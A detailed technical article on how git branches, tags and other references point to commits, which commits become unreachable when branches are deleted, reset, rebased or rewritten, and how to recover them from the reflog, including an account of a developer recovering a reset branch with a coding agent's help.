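# Git branches and references as pointers: when deleting or resetting them loses commits

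## Commits, branches and tags: what git stores and how names point to it

Git is a version control system, a program that records successive states of a set of files so that people can return to an earlier state, or work on several sets of changes in parallel and combine them later. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version in 2005 for work on the Linux kernel, and nearly all professional programmers now use Git. Each recorded state is called a commit. A branch, such as `main` or `feature`, is a name that points to a commit and moves forward when someone adds a new commit to the branch.

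Coding agents are AI systems that edit code and run commands for a user. Some of the git commands they run delete branches. When an agent deletes a branch, is the work on it lost?

Deleting or resetting a branch usually doesn't lose commits, and never does so immediately. The command removes or moves a name, but the commits stay in the repository. Git deletes them later only if no other name or log entry leads to them by then. Uncommitted files are easier to lose. Whether work is at risk therefore depends on what git has stored and which names still lead to it.

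### A small repository

A repository stores a project's history, usually in a hidden folder called `.git` beside the project's files. An example repository has five commits, A to E. A developer made A, B and C on `main`, then started a second branch, `feature`, from B and added D and E there for a login page. A server holds another copy of the repository. The developer has sent it D but not yet E.

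```
On the developer's machine

    A---B---C        main, origin/main        HEAD -> main
         \
          D---E      feature
          ^
          origin/feature

On the server

    A---B---C        main
         \
          D          feature
```

`HEAD` points to the branch the developer is working on. `origin` is the usual name for the server, and `origin/feature` is a local record of the commit that the server's `feature` pointed to when the two machines last communicated.

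As for the files: A contains `README.md` and `app.py`, B edits `app.py`, C edits `README.md`, D adds `login.py`, and E edits `login.py`.

### Objects

Git stores all committed content as objects, and its data-model manual lists four types. A blob holds the contents of one file, without the file's name. A tree represents a directory and lists each item's name, its file type and the ID of the blob or tree that holds its contents. A commit holds the ID of the tree for the project's top directory, the IDs of its parent commits, an author and a committer with times, and a message. The first commit in a repository has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a merge commit has two or more. The fourth type, the tag object, holds the ID and type of another object, plus the tagger's name, a date and a message.

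A commit is a snapshot of every file, not a list of changes, so git shows what a commit changed by comparing it with its parent. Commits share any content they have in common, which saves disk space. In the manual's example, a commit changes two files in a repository of 1,000, and git writes two new blobs and reuses the IDs of the other 998. The login-page repository contains sixteen objects: five commits, five trees and six blobs (two versions of each of three files).

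Every object's ID is a cryptographic hash of its type and contents, a fixed-length fingerprint that is, in practice, different for every input. It usually appears as 40 hexadecimal digits. This means nobody can change a commit. Suppose the developer wants to correct a typo in D's message. The corrected commit has a different hash, so it is a new object, D′, and D still exists unchanged. E contains D's ID, so it still follows D, and git has to write a new commit, E′, to follow D′. Even `git commit --amend` creates a new commit with the same parent as the old one.

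The parent links join the commits into a graph. Each link runs from a commit to its parent, so Git can follow them from E to D, from D to B and from B to A, but not in the other direction. B doesn't contain the ID of C or D, because neither existed when the developer made B. For the same reason, the links can never form a loop. No other commit links to a commit at the end of a line, like E, so Git has to get E's ID from outside the graph.

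### References

A reference, or ref, is a name that points to an object, usually a commit, or to another reference. Most refs are in a hierarchy under `refs/`, and git handles each one according to its place there.

Branches are under `refs/heads/`. According to Git's data-model manual, a branch refers to one commit ID, that of the latest commit on the branch. To show the branch's history, git starts at that commit and follows the parents back. So `feature` holds only the ID of E, not that of D. A and B are in the history of both branches but belong to neither.

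Git's documentation uses the word "branch" inconsistently. Its glossary defines a branch as "a line of development" and calls the reference at its tip a "head", which is where the `heads` in `refs/heads/` comes from. Programmers use "branch" for both the line of development and the reference. Someone with the glossary's definition in mind may well expect "delete the feature branch" to make commits D and E disappear, but git's command removes the reference instead.

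Git moves the current branch to each new commit. If the developer commits while `feature` is the current branch, git writes a new commit F with E as its parent, then changes `feature` to point to F. A tag, stored under `refs/tags/`, normally keeps pointing to the same object and typically marks a release. A lightweight tag is a reference that points straight to a commit (or, rarely, to a blob or a tree). For an annotated tag, the reference points to a tag object, which points to the commit and contains the message and perhaps a signature. Deleting an annotated tag removes the reference, but the tag object remains in the repository for a time, as does a commit after its branch is deleted.

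`HEAD` is normally a symbolic reference, which means it points to a branch rather than directly to a commit. It contains a line such as `ref: refs/heads/main`, so git looks up `main` to find the commit. `git commit` also uses this line to find which branch to move.

`HEAD` can also hold a commit ID directly, and git's term for that state is "detached HEAD". It happens whenever someone checks out a commit by its ID, or by a tag, to look at an old version. Committing still works there. If the developer checks out B and commits X, the result is this:

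```
          X          HEAD
         /
    A---B---C        main, origin/main
         \
          D---E      feature
```

Only `HEAD` leads to X. When the developer then runs `git checkout main`, `HEAD` points to `main` again and no reference leads to X, even though nobody deleted a branch. According to the manual for `git checkout`, which describes a similar case, git's routine clean-up will eventually delete such commits unless someone first creates a reference to them, such as a branch or tag. To do that after switching to `main`, the developer first has to recover X's ID, usually from the reflog, a local log of the commits each reference has pointed to.

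`origin/main` and `origin/feature` are remote-tracking branches, and their full names begin with `refs/remotes/origin/`. Each is a local reference that holds a commit ID, but git moves it after contacting the server, not when the developer commits. Tools can also create their own references anywhere under `refs/`. For example, `git stash`, which sets unfinished changes aside, uses `refs/stash`.

### Where git keeps references

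In git's traditional storage format, called "files", each reference is a small text file. The branch `feature` is the file `.git/refs/heads/feature`, which contains E's ID and a line break, 41 bytes in total.

An agent that lists the files in `.git/refs/heads` may miss some branches. Keeping one file per reference is wasteful in a repository with thousands of tags, so the command `git pack-refs` gathers references into a single file, `.git/packed-refs`. Git's manual for that command explains that when git finds no separate file for a reference, it looks in `packed-refs`. The next update to a packed branch creates a separate file again. A branch that nobody has updated for a while may therefore be intact but have no file under `.git/refs/heads`. The same manual notes, under "Bugs", that older documentation may still say a branch's file exists when it means that the branch exists.

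Linked worktrees can also cause mistakes. A linked worktree is an additional folder of working files attached to the same repository, which lets two people or agents work on different branches at once. For most references, git ignores the worktree's own `refs` folder and reads the shared repository's, according to Git's manual on repository layout.

Git's *reftable* specification describes a newer format that stores all references in binary files under `.git/reftable/`, so they can't be found by looking in `.git/refs`. A few dummy files remain so that old versions of git still recognise `.git` as a repository. `.git/HEAD` points to a branch called `.invalid`, and `.git/refs/heads` is a plain file where older tools expect a folder. Anyone reading these files directly would wrongly conclude that the repository has no branches and a broken `HEAD`.

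Git's new format is mostly meant to handle repositories with very many references. In the specification's measurements on the Android project's repository, which had 866,000 references, finding one with nothing yet in memory took about 0.4 seconds in `packed-refs` and 34 microseconds in reftable. To delete a reference from `packed-refs` in the files format, git has to rewrite the whole file, whereas in reftable it adds a marker that the reference no longer exists.

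The files format is still the default. Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* lists plans for version 3.0 to make reftable the default for new repositories, if other implementations of git can read it. Version 3.0 would also replace SHA-1, the hash function behind the 40-digit IDs, with the stronger SHA-256 for new repositories. As of early December 2026, version 3.0 is not out. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), the project's contributors agreed at their September summit to release version 2.98 in December 2026, then 2.99 and 3.0 together in spring 2027. Users can already choose reftable.

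The safe way to list references is with git's own commands, which work whichever storage format the repository uses. `git branch --all` lists local and remote-tracking branches, and `git for-each-ref` lists everything under `refs/`.

### Reachability

A commit is safe from deletion as long as it is reachable. Git's data-model manual defines an object as reachable if git can get to it by starting from any reference or reflog and following links from tags to the objects they tag, from commits to their parents and trees, and from trees to the blobs and trees they contain. Git may delete unreachable objects, but the manual states, "Reachable objects will never be deleted."

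A single reference of any type, such as a branch or a tag, stops git's own cleanup from deleting a commit and all of its ancestors. It doesn't protect them if someone deletes the `.git` folder.

The manual's definition counts reflogs as starting points, while the glossary's entry for "unreachable object" mentions only branches, tags and other references. A commit that survives only in a reflog is therefore reachable under the manual's definition but not under the glossary's. The manual is the better guide to what git will delete, since git keeps such a commit until the log entry expires. The search for reachable objects also does not follow links to submodules, which are separate repositories nested inside a project. The outer project's tree records the ID of a commit in the inner repository, but the outer repository has no copy of that commit. If the inner repository loses the commit, the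 outer one still has only the ID.

For a decision about one particular reference, the commits to look at are its exclusive commits: those reachable from it and from no other reference in the same repository. In the login-page example they come out as follows. (`HEAD` has no row because it leads to commits only by way of `main`.)

| Where | Reference | Points to | Reachable commits | Exclusive commits |
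|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | `main` | C | A, B, C | none |
| Developer's machine | `origin/main` | C | A, B, C | none |
| Developer's machine | `feature` | E | A, B, D, E | E |
| Developer's machine | `origin/feature` | D | A, B, D | none |
| Server | `main` | C | A, B, C | C |
| Server | `feature` | D | A, B, D | D |

Suppose an agent deletes the local `feature` branch. A and B are safe because `main` leads to them, and D is safe because `origin/feature` still points to it. E is at risk because no remaining reference leads to it and the server never received a copy. Losing E would mean losing three of the sixteen objects: the commit itself, its tree and the second version of `login.py`. They are still on the disk after the deletion, and for now the reflog of `HEAD` has E's ID, because the developer had `feature` checked out when making the commit.

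### Staged and uncommitted work

All of this protects only commits. A developer's latest changes are often still uncommitted, in the working tree or the index (the staging area).

The working tree is the set of ordinary files that the developer edits. If the developer adds a paragraph to `README.md` and saves the file, git has no copy of the paragraph. It hasn't created an object or ID for the paragraph or recorded it in any log.

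The index, or staging area, lists the files for the next commit with a blob ID for each. Running `git add README.md` stores the file's new contents as a blob and records its ID in the index, but no reference leads to the blob yet. If the developer edits the file and stages it again, the newer blob's ID replaces the older one in the index. The staged contents become reachable only when `git commit` turns the list into trees, writes a commit that points to them, and moves the branch to that commit.

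Some commands that seem safer than deleting a branch can permanently destroy uncommitted work. By default, `git checkout feature` does not switch branches if that would overwrite the developer's changes to a file. With `--force`, it discards those changes, along with any untracked files in the way, according to Git's checkout manual. `git checkout -- README.md` replaces the file with the version in the index, so the new paragraph is lost if the developer had not staged it. Files that the project tells git to ignore, often local settings or passwords, have even less protection. If the branch being switched to contains a file of the same name, git overwrites the ignored file by default, without a message.

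## What deleting, resetting and rebasing do to branches and commits

Deleting, resetting or rebasing a branch doesn't itself delete any commits. Deleting a branch removes its reference, resetting moves the reference, and rebasing writes new commits and moves the reference to them. Afterwards, some of the old commits may have no reference leading to them, and a developer can work out in advance which ones.

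### Which commits a deletion exposes

Call a commit exposed if no reference leads to it any more, so that at most a log entry protects it from git's cleanup. Write R(x) for the set of commits reachable from reference x. Deleting a reference r exposes

```
X(r)  =  R(r)  \  ⋃ R(s)       for all references s other than r
```

In words, take everything reachable from r and subtract everything reachable from any other reference. What remains is r's exclusive commits. The command `git rev-list` does the same subtraction:

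```
git rev-list refs/heads/feature --not --exclude=refs/heads/feature --all
```

`--all` means every reference plus `HEAD`, and `--not` omits the commits reachable from them from the output. `--exclude` keeps `feature` out of `--all`. Without it, git would omit every commit on `feature` and always print nothing.

In the login-page repository, the command prints only E's ID as long as `origin/feature` stays at D. If the developer deletes `origin/feature` too, nothing leads to D either:

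```
git rev-list refs/heads/feature refs/remotes/origin/feature --not \
    --exclude=refs/heads/feature \
    --exclude=refs/remotes/origin/feature --all
```

This prints both E and D. Testing the two references separately prints only E for `feature` and nothing for `origin/feature`, so anyone who deletes several references together has to test them together. In the worst case, two branches point to the same commit. Neither has any exclusive commits, so a script that tests every branch first and then deletes those that passed will remove both names.

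The test for moving a reference is nearly the same, except that the new position also protects commits: R(old position), minus R(new position), minus everything the other references lead to. There is a trap if the branch is the current one. `HEAD` leads to it, and `--all` includes `HEAD`, so the output is empty. Replacing `--all` with `--glob='refs/*'` leaves `HEAD` out:

```
git rev-list feature --not D --exclude=refs/heads/feature --glob='refs/*'
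```

This lists what moving the current branch `feature` back to D would expose (with D's ID in place of the letter).

You can also start from the commit. According to Git's manual for `git refs`, `git refs list --contains` followed by E's ID lists the references that lead to E. If the list has one line, that reference is the only thing protecting E.

The table shows what the main commands do to the example. Each row starts from the original state, with `main` as the current branch for the two `git branch` commands and `feature` for the others.

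| Command | Reference | New objects | Index and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git branch -D feature` | deletes `feature` | none | unchanged |
| `git branch -f feature B` | `feature` from E to B | none | unchanged |
| `git reset --soft D` | `feature` from E to D | none | unchanged |
| `git reset --mixed D` | `feature` from E to D | none | index matches D |
| `git reset --hard D` | `feature` from E to D | none | both match D |
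| `git commit --amend` (new message only) | `feature` from E to E′ | one commit | unchanged |
| `git rebase main` | `feature` from E to E′ | two commits, two trees | both match E′ |
| `git history drop B` | `feature` from E to E′, `main` from C to C′ | three commits, three trees | both match E′ |

Each of these commands leaves only E unreachable from any branch, because the remote-tracking branches don't move and still reach every other commit. Deleting the branch therefore puts no more commits at risk than correcting a typo in its last commit message.

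### Deleting or moving a branch by name

`git branch -d feature` removes the reference and prints the commit ID it held, as in `Deleted branch feature (was b3ebf58).` Running `git branch feature b3ebf58` recreates the branch at that commit. According to Git's manual for `git branch`, the deletion also removes the branch's reflog, so the branch's earlier positions have to be found in another log, usually that of `HEAD`.

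According to TheServerSide's guide to deleting branches, Git won't delete a branch while someone has it checked out, so the developer has to switch to another branch first. The same applies to a branch in use in a linked worktree. Since version 2.56, `git branch -d` also reports when an active bisect (a search for the commit that introduced a bug) prevents it from deleting a branch, according to Git's release notes.

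`-D` is short for `--delete --force`. It skips the check that the branch is merged, and it works even if the reference doesn't point to a valid commit. It still won't delete the current branch. With `-r`, the command deletes a remote-tracking branch, and git skips the merge check even with `-d`. For example, `git branch -d -r origin/feature` removes the local record of the server's `feature` branch. If the server still has the branch, the next fetch normally recreates the record.

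`git branch -f feature B` moves the existing branch `feature` to commit `B`. It exposes commits as easily as `-D` does and gives less warning, since git doesn't check whether the branch is merged or print its old commit ID. The branch does keep its reflog. Renaming can also expose commits. `git branch -M draft feature` renames `draft` to `feature` even if `feature` already exists. The new `feature` points to `draft`'s latest commit, and any commits reachable only from the old `feature` are exposed.

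### What "merged" means to `git branch -d`

Before `git branch -d` deletes a branch, git checks that the branch's latest commit is reachable from its upstream (the branch it is set up to pull from), or from `HEAD` if it has no upstream. The rule dates from a change in December 2009. Jonathan Nieder later added it to the manual, describing a branch that passes the check as safe to delete "without second thought".

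The upstream of `feature` would normally be `origin/feature`, which is at D. E isn't reachable from D, so `git branch -d feature` fails. If the developer pushes E, `origin/feature` moves to E, and the same command succeeds even though `main` contains neither D nor E. Git does warn that the branch isn't merged to `HEAD`. A successful `-d` in this case shows only that the commits were pushed, not that the login page is in `main`.

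The check can also be too strict. If a tag points to E, all the commits stay reachable after `feature` is deleted, but the check ignores tags, so git still won't delete the branch. For a branch without an upstream, the result also depends on what is checked out. Git won't delete `feature` while the developer is on `main`, but will if they are on another branch that started at E.

When the check does pass, some other reference leads to the branch's latest commit, and therefore to all the earlier ones. But that reference may not last. It may be a remote-tracking branch that the next cleanup deletes, or a detached `HEAD` that moves when the developer switches branches.

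`git branch --merged`, by contrast, ignores upstreams and lists the branches whose latest commit is reachable from `HEAD`, or from a commit given on the command line. The manual recommends it for finding branches that are safe to delete. GitLab describes a common cleanup command that passes the output of `git branch --merged main` to `git branch --delete`, and notes that this command misses branches merged into `origin/main` but not yet into the local `main`.

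Git 2.56 adds `git branch --delete-merged`, which deletes every branch whose latest commit is reachable from its configured upstream, according to the Japanese edition of GitLab's release post, *Git 2.56.0の新機能とGit 3.0リリース計画の概要* (2026). The option is meant for branches whose upstream is the shared branch they will eventually be merged into, such as `origin/main`.

A missing or matching upstream proves little about whether a branch has been merged, and the option's design reflects this. In a June draft, *branch* (Nordgren, 2026), the option was called `--prune-merged` and kept any branch whose upstream no longer existed locally, because the disappearance "is not, on its own, evidence of integration". It also kept any branch that pushes to its own upstream, such as `feature` in the example, because such a branch always looks fully merged after a push. The option read only local references, so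 a developer has to fetch first to get a current answer. An earlier proposal, *fetch* (Nordgren), included a `force` setting that would have deleted branches during a fetch without this check, leaving the reflog as the only way to recover them.

### Squash merges: the content is in `main`, the commits are not

Many teams merge a finished branch by squashing it, which means combining all its changes into one new commit on `main`. If the developer squashes `feature`, the result is this:

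```
    A---B---C---S      main
         \
          D---E        feature
```

S contains the whole login page. Its `login.py` is the same blob as E's, so git had to write only two new objects, S and its tree. But S has a single parent, C, and no link leads from S to D or E, so E isn't reachable from `main`. If `feature` has no upstream, `git branch -d feature` checks it against the current branch, `main`, and refuses to delete it, even though `main` already contains its work.

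The refusal is correct in that commits D and E are not in the history of `main`. If the developer overrides it with `-D` and `origin/feature` is deleted too, no reference leads to five objects: D, E, their two trees and the first version of `login.py`. The finished login page is safe in `main`, but the developer may lose that first version and the two separate commits, with their messages and dates. Teams that squash have usually decided that they can do without these.

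In a project that squashes everything, developers often need `-D` to delete finished branches, and this habit is dangerous because `-D` also deletes unfinished ones. If someone adds a commit F to `feature` after the squash, `-d` fails with the same message as before, so a developer can't tell from the message that F exists nowhere else.

To find out whether the content has arrived, the developer has to compare content. One way is a trial merge:

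```
git merge-tree --write-tree main feature
git rev-parse main^{tree}
```

The first command merges the two branches without changing any file or reference and prints the ID of the resulting tree. The second prints the ID of `main`'s current tree. If the IDs are equal, merging `feature` would add nothing to `main`. With F on the branch, they would normally differ. This method may fail once someone has edited the same file on `main`, because the trial merge can report a conflict that a person has to examine. `git cherry main feature` compares the changes commit by commit, so it detects commits copied to `main` individually but not two commits squashed into one.

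A branch can also keep commits whose changes are no longer in its files. If the developer merges `feature` normally and later reverts the merge, D and E remain reachable from `main`, but `login.py` is no longer among its current files. If the developer has also pushed E, so that `origin/feature` leads to it, `git branch -d feature` will then succeed, and the login page can still be recovered from the history.

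### Resetting a branch

`git reset` moves the current branch to the commit given on the command line, and `HEAD` still points to the same branch. Running `git reset --hard feature` on `main` moves `main` to E, though the command is easy to misread as resetting `feature`. C then survives only because `origin/main` still points to it.

The three main modes differ in what else they change. Suppose `feature` is the current branch, with no uncommitted work, and the developer resets it to D:

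- `--soft` moves only the branch. The index still holds E's version of `login.py`, so E's edit now appears as a staged change, and `git commit` would record it again in a new commit.
- `--mixed`, the default, also resets the index. The edit remains in the file but is no longer staged.
- `--hard` resets the index and the files, so the edit disappears from the working tree too.

All three put the same commit, E, at risk. Before each one, git saves the branch's old position in a reference called `ORIG_HEAD`, which is useful for an immediate undo. A later reset, merge or rebase will overwrite this reference, so it doesn't give lasting protection, and `--all` doesn't include it.

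Git's manual for `git reset` lists `git reset --hard HEAD~3`, which moves a branch back three commits, under the heading "Undo commits permanently", but the command does not make the loss permanent. In a worked example in Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a hard reset moves `master` from the fifth commit to the third, leaving the last two unreachable from any branch. Creating a branch at the fifth commit, whose ID is in the reflog, recovers both, because the fifth links to the fourth. The reset manual also describes a more careful method, which is to create a branch such as `topic/wip` at the current commit before resetting. The new branch keeps the three commits reachable.

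Besides moving the branch, a hard reset overwrites uncommitted changes, which generally can't be recovered. Git has no copy of edits that were never staged. Even a plain `git reset --hard`, which leaves the branch where it is, overwrites uncommitted changes, and it may also overwrite untracked files. `git reset --keep` is a safer way to move a branch because it stops if a file it needs to change has local edits.

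### Amending, rebasing and dropping commits

Other commands write replacement commits before they move the branch. The simplest is `git commit --amend`. If you use it to correct only E's message, git writes a replacement commit, E′, that reuses E's tree, then moves `feature` to E′. Correcting `login.py` would also require a new blob and a new tree. Only the current branch moves, so a tag or second branch at E stays there.

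A rebase does the same for a series of commits. With `feature` as the current branch, `git rebase main` finds the commits on `feature` that `main` lacks, which are D and E. Git detaches `HEAD` at C, applies D's change there and writes the result as D′, then applies E's change and writes E′. Only when all this has worked does it move `feature`:

```
              D'---E'     feature        HEAD -> feature
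             /
    A---B---C             main, origin/main
         \
          D---E
          ^
          origin/feature
```

Rebasing leaves D and E where they were, although programmers often describe it as moving them. It creates new commits, D′ and E′, with similar changes. Unlike the old commits' trees, the new ones contain C's version of `README.md`. D is now reachable only from `origin/feature`, and E isn't reachable from any reference. The developer needs to force push to get the new version onto the server.

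The old commits usually aren't needed after a clean rebase. But if the developer resolves a conflict wrongly or drops a commit from the list by mistake, the old commit E may be the only complete copy of the work as it was before the rebase.

An ordinary rebase moves one branch, but the experimental command `git history` rewrites commits for all the local branches that contain them. Git 2.56 added the subcommand `drop`, which removes a single commit and replays the commits after it onto the removed commit's parent. Before that, developers ran `git rebase -i` to open a list of commits in an editor, then marked the ones they wanted to remove.

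Take `git history drop B`. B is in the history of both `main` and `feature`, so git replays C, D and E without B's edit to `app.py` and moves both branches:

```
        C'                main
       /
      A---D'---E'         feature
```

According to Git's manual, `git history` rewrites both branches by default, even when only one of them is the current branch. A developer who wants to remove B from `main` and forgets about `feature` will therefore rewrite both. `--update-refs=head` limits the change to the current branch. `git rebase --update-refs` can also move additional branches, but only those that point into the range of commits it is rebasing. *The git history command deserves more attention* notes that `git history` moves more branches than that.

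`git history drop` has other safeguards. It stops before changing any reference if it would overwrite local edits, and it doesn't carry out a drop that leads to a conflict. `git history drop D` would fail because E edits a file that D created, which causes a conflict. The command can't remove merge commits or the first commit in a repository. With `--dry-run`, it prints the reference changes it would make without making them, but it still writes the new commits.

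A newer development version of Git's manual describes a further subcommand, `squash`, that combines a range of commits into one. The new commit gets the tree of the newest commit in the range. If the developer squashes D and E, `feature` will point to a new commit with the same files and tree ID as before, but no link to D or E. Comparing the files before and after would show no difference, even though E would be exposed to loss. The subcommand does not change tags or remote-tracking branches.

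Tools such as `git filter-repo` apply the same kind of rewriting to a whole repository.

### Deleting and moving tags

`git tag -d v1.0` removes the tag's reference and prints the ID it held. Git doesn't check whether the tagged commit has been merged, so the deletion needs no force option. If a team tags a release and then deletes the release branch, the tag may be the only reference to the last few commits, and deleting it exposes them to garbage collection.

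`git tag -f v1.0 C` moves an existing tag to C and again prints the old ID. If the new tag is annotated, git also writes a new tag object, and any old tag object, which contains the old message and any signature, loses its reference.

The printed ID is worth keeping because git logs changes to branches, remote-tracking branches, notes and `HEAD` by default, but not tags, according to Git's manual for `git update-ref`. If nobody ever checked out the tagged commit on that machine, the terminal output may be the only local record of its ID.

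### Editing references directly

Scripts and other tools often use `git update-ref`, which sets a reference to a given ID or, with `-d`, deletes it. It doesn't create commits or change files, and it skips the safety checks in `git branch`, including the one that protects the current branch. Setting the current branch to D this way has much the same effect as a soft reset. Deleting the current branch leaves `HEAD` pointing to a name that doesn't exist, so the next commit will have no parent, like the first commit in a new repository.

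`git update-ref` has one safeguard that `git branch` lacks. The caller can include the ID that the reference should hold, and git makes the change only if the reference still holds that ID. Suppose an agent checks `feature`, finds that its latest commit, E, is safely on the server, and decides to delete the branch. Before it does, a second agent commits F to the branch. `git branch -D feature` would delete the branch and leave F with no branch pointing to it. `git update-ref -d refs/heads/feature` followed by E's ID would fail because the branch has moved. With `--stdin`, the command can make several such changes at once, and by default it makes none of them if any of the old IDs doesn't match.

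Version 2.56 offers the same operations under clearer names, as the new `git refs` subcommands `create`, `delete`, `update` and `rename`. According to Git's source documentation for the command, `create` and `rename` fail if the new name already exists, so unlike `git branch -M` they can't replace a branch by accident. `delete` and `update` accept the expected old ID. `git refs update` deletes the reference if the new ID is all zeros, which could surprise someone writing a script.

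Writing an ID directly to a file under `.git/refs` is worse than any of these, even in a repository that uses the files format, because Git doesn't check the old value or add the change to the reflog.

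## The reflog: git's local record of where each name has pointed

To recover a commit that no reference leads to, a developer needs its ID, which Git has usually recorded in a reflog (short for "reference log").

### What an entry holds

In the files format, each reference's log is a text file under `.git/logs`, and git adds a line whenever the reference moves. Suppose the developer committed E on 1 September 2026. Git then added this line to `.git/logs/refs/heads/feature` (with letters here in place of the full IDs):

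```
D E Dev <dev@example.com> 1788256800 +0000  commit: Edit login.py
```

Each line in the reflog holds the old commit ID, the new one, the name and email address of the person who moved the reference, the time in seconds since the start of 1970, the time zone and a reason for the move. If a developer pulls a colleague's commit, the line records the developer's name even though the colleague is the commit's author.

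`git reflog feature` prints the log with the newest entry first:

```
E feature@{0}: commit: Edit login.py
D feature@{1}: commit: Add login.py
B feature@{2}: branch: Created from B
```

This view leaves out each entry's old ID, which normally repeats the ID on the line below. Adding `--date=iso` replaces the numbers in braces with times.

### Reading `feature@{1}` and `HEAD@{1}`

`feature@{1}` is the commit that `feature` pointed to before its latest move, and `feature@{2}` is the one before that. The number counts moves of the reference, whereas `feature~1` is the parent of the commit `feature` points to now. In the log above both `feature@{1}` and `feature~1` are D, but if the developer now amends E, `feature@{1}` becomes E and `feature~1` is still D.

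`HEAD` has a log too, and plain `git reflog` prints it. In the example, with `main` checked out again, it looks like this:

```
C HEAD@{0}: checkout: moving from feature to main
E HEAD@{1}: commit: Edit login.py
D HEAD@{2}: commit: Add login.py
B HEAD@{3}: checkout: moving from main to feature
C HEAD@{4}: commit: Edit README.md
B HEAD@{5}: commit: Edit app.py
A HEAD@{6}: commit (initial): Add README.md and app.py
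```

So `HEAD@{1}` is E. Although `@` alone is short for `HEAD`, `@{1}` refers to an entry in the current branch's log, according to Git's manual on naming revisions. Here the current branch is `main`, whose previous position was B, so running `git reset --hard @{1}` to get back to the login page will move `main` back by one commit instead.

The braces can also hold a date, as in `feature@{yesterday}`, which gives the local reference's position at that time. If a colleague made a commit last week and the developer pulled it today, `main@{1.week.ago}` doesn't include it. If the date is earlier than the first entry, git only prints a warning and uses the oldest position it has, so a script that ignores warnings may restore the wrong commit. A number that is too high produces an error. Some shells, such as PowerShell, need quotation marks around these expressions.

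### `HEAD`'s log and a branch's own log

`HEAD`'s log covers every branch the developer works on and includes each switch between them. A branch's own log has only that branch's moves, including those made while another branch was current. If the developer runs `git branch -f feature B` from `main`, git adds an entry to `feature`'s log and none to `HEAD`'s. In the earlier example, the developer made commit X with a detached `HEAD`, so only `HEAD`'s log has X.

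The branch's log is usually easier to use after a rebase. If the developer switches to `feature` and rebases it onto `main`, `HEAD`'s log gets an entry for each step:

```
E' HEAD@{0}: rebase (finish): returning to refs/heads/feature
E' HEAD@{1}: rebase (pick): Edit login.py
D' HEAD@{2}: rebase (pick): Add login.py
C  HEAD@{3}: rebase (start): checkout main
E  HEAD@{4}: checkout: moving from main to feature
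```

The old E is four moves back in HEAD's reflog, and after a rebase of thirty commits it would be more than thirty moves back. But `feature` moved only once, when the rebase finished, so `feature@{1}` is E no matter how many commits the rebase copied.

### Recovering a deleted branch

Suppose the developer, on `main`, runs `git branch -D feature` and then closes the terminal window, losing the ID that git printed. `git reflog feature` fails because the branch's log is gone. Deleting the branch didn't move `HEAD`, so the second line of `HEAD`'s log still has E's ID with the message "commit: Edit login.py".

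The next step is to check that this is the right commit. Several lines may have similar messages, and the branch's last commit is usually the newest one before a switch away from it. `git log E --not main` (with the real ID in place of E) lists the commits in its history that `main` lacks, E and D. Then one command restores the branch:

```
git branch feature E
```

`git branch feature HEAD@{1}` would also work, but only until `HEAD` moves again and E becomes `HEAD@{2}`. The ID is safer.

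Wizard Zines, which publishes comics about programming tools, describes much the same procedure and suggests either `git branch` or `git reset --hard` for the last step. `git branch` is the better choice in an emergency, because a hard reset moves the current branch and overwrites uncommitted changes.

The restored branch's reflog starts again with a single entry. The branch also has no upstream, because git removed that setting when it deleted the old branch. `git branch --set-upstream-to=origin/feature feature` restores the setting.

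If the developer has deleted several branches and doesn't know what is missing, git can list every commit that a log leads to and no reference does:

```
git rev-list --reflog --not --all
```

After the deletion in the example, this prints only E's ID. It leaves out D because the remote-tracking branch `origin/feature` still points to it, and `--all` includes remote-tracking branches.

### A branch of 46 commits, reset by mistake

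Daniel Saidi's *Some things are never truly lost* (2026) describes a recovery of this kind with a coding agent's help. He had spent more than two weeks on version 11.0 of KeyboardKit, his commercial software project, partly with an outside expert on Swift concurrency. The branch, `v11_0`, had 46 commits.

In late August, he was about to merge `main` into `v11_0` when he noticed a bug in `main`. He decided to rebase the fix into the original commit rather than add a new one, which was awkward because he had already merged `main` into `v11_0` once. To start clean, he meant to reset his local `v11_0` to the server's version, but he reset it to `main` instead and then force pushed. Now `v11_0` pointed to the same commit as `main` both on his machine and on GitHub.

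Believing the work was gone, he created a new branch from `main` and started writing it all again. A few commits in, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which already had a session open in the repository. He told it that he had deleted the branch and asked whether it had a copy of the old code somewhere. It had no need of one. It replied that git usually keeps such commits in the reflog and as dangling objects, and went to look. It found hundreds of old commits, among them the last one before the reset, and this command brought back the branch:

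```
git branch -f v11_0 1ebf4628
```

The `-f` was necessary because `v11_0` still existed. Saidi had only moved the branch, not deleted it as he had described, so its own reflog should have survived too. Unless he had moved the branch again since, `v11_0@{1}` would have referred to the lost commit. The command also changed only his local repository, so he had to push again to update GitHub's copy.

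This is only one case, and it was easy to recover from with git because he had made the mistake the day before he published the post, in the same repository where he had done the work, and everything he wanted back was in commits. The agent helped by identifying where to look and answering the question he should have asked.

Two of Saidi's lessons need some qualification. As he writes, every `rebase (start)` line in the log file records the branch's position before the rebase, because it has both the old and new IDs. But `git reflog` prints only the new one. In the rebase above, the `rebase (start)` line shows C, and the old position, E, is on the line below. A commit often does stay for 30 days after its branch moves, as he also writes, but git doesn't count the 30 days from the move.

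### `ORIG_HEAD`

Developers can undo some mistakes without the reflog. Like `git reset`, the commands `git merge`, `git rebase` and `git am` (which applies patches from email) save the old position of `HEAD` in `ORIG_HEAD`. After the rebase above, `ORIG_HEAD` is E, while `HEAD@{1}` is E′. If the developer notices the problem immediately, `git reset --hard ORIG_HEAD` returns `feature` to where it was, but it also discards uncommitted changes.

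A `git pull` that merges or rebases also overwrites `ORIG_HEAD`. So does a `git reset` in the middle of a rebase, in which case `feature@{1}` is more reliable. `git branch -D`, `git branch -f` and `git commit --amend` don't set `ORIG_HEAD`, so after one of those commands it may hold an older position unrelated to the mistake.

### Where the log gives no help

Git deletes a branch's reflog along with the branch. In *Keeping reflogs on branch deletion*, a 2008 thread on the Git mailing list, Brian Downing asked why Git couldn't keep the log and record the deletion in it. A reply explained that if someone deletes a branch called `foo` and later creates `foo/bar`, Git needs to create a folder at the path where the old log file would still be.

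Renaming a branch is usually safe because its reflog moves to the new name. But if `git branch -M draft feature` replaces an existing `feature` branch, Git also deletes the old branch's reflog.

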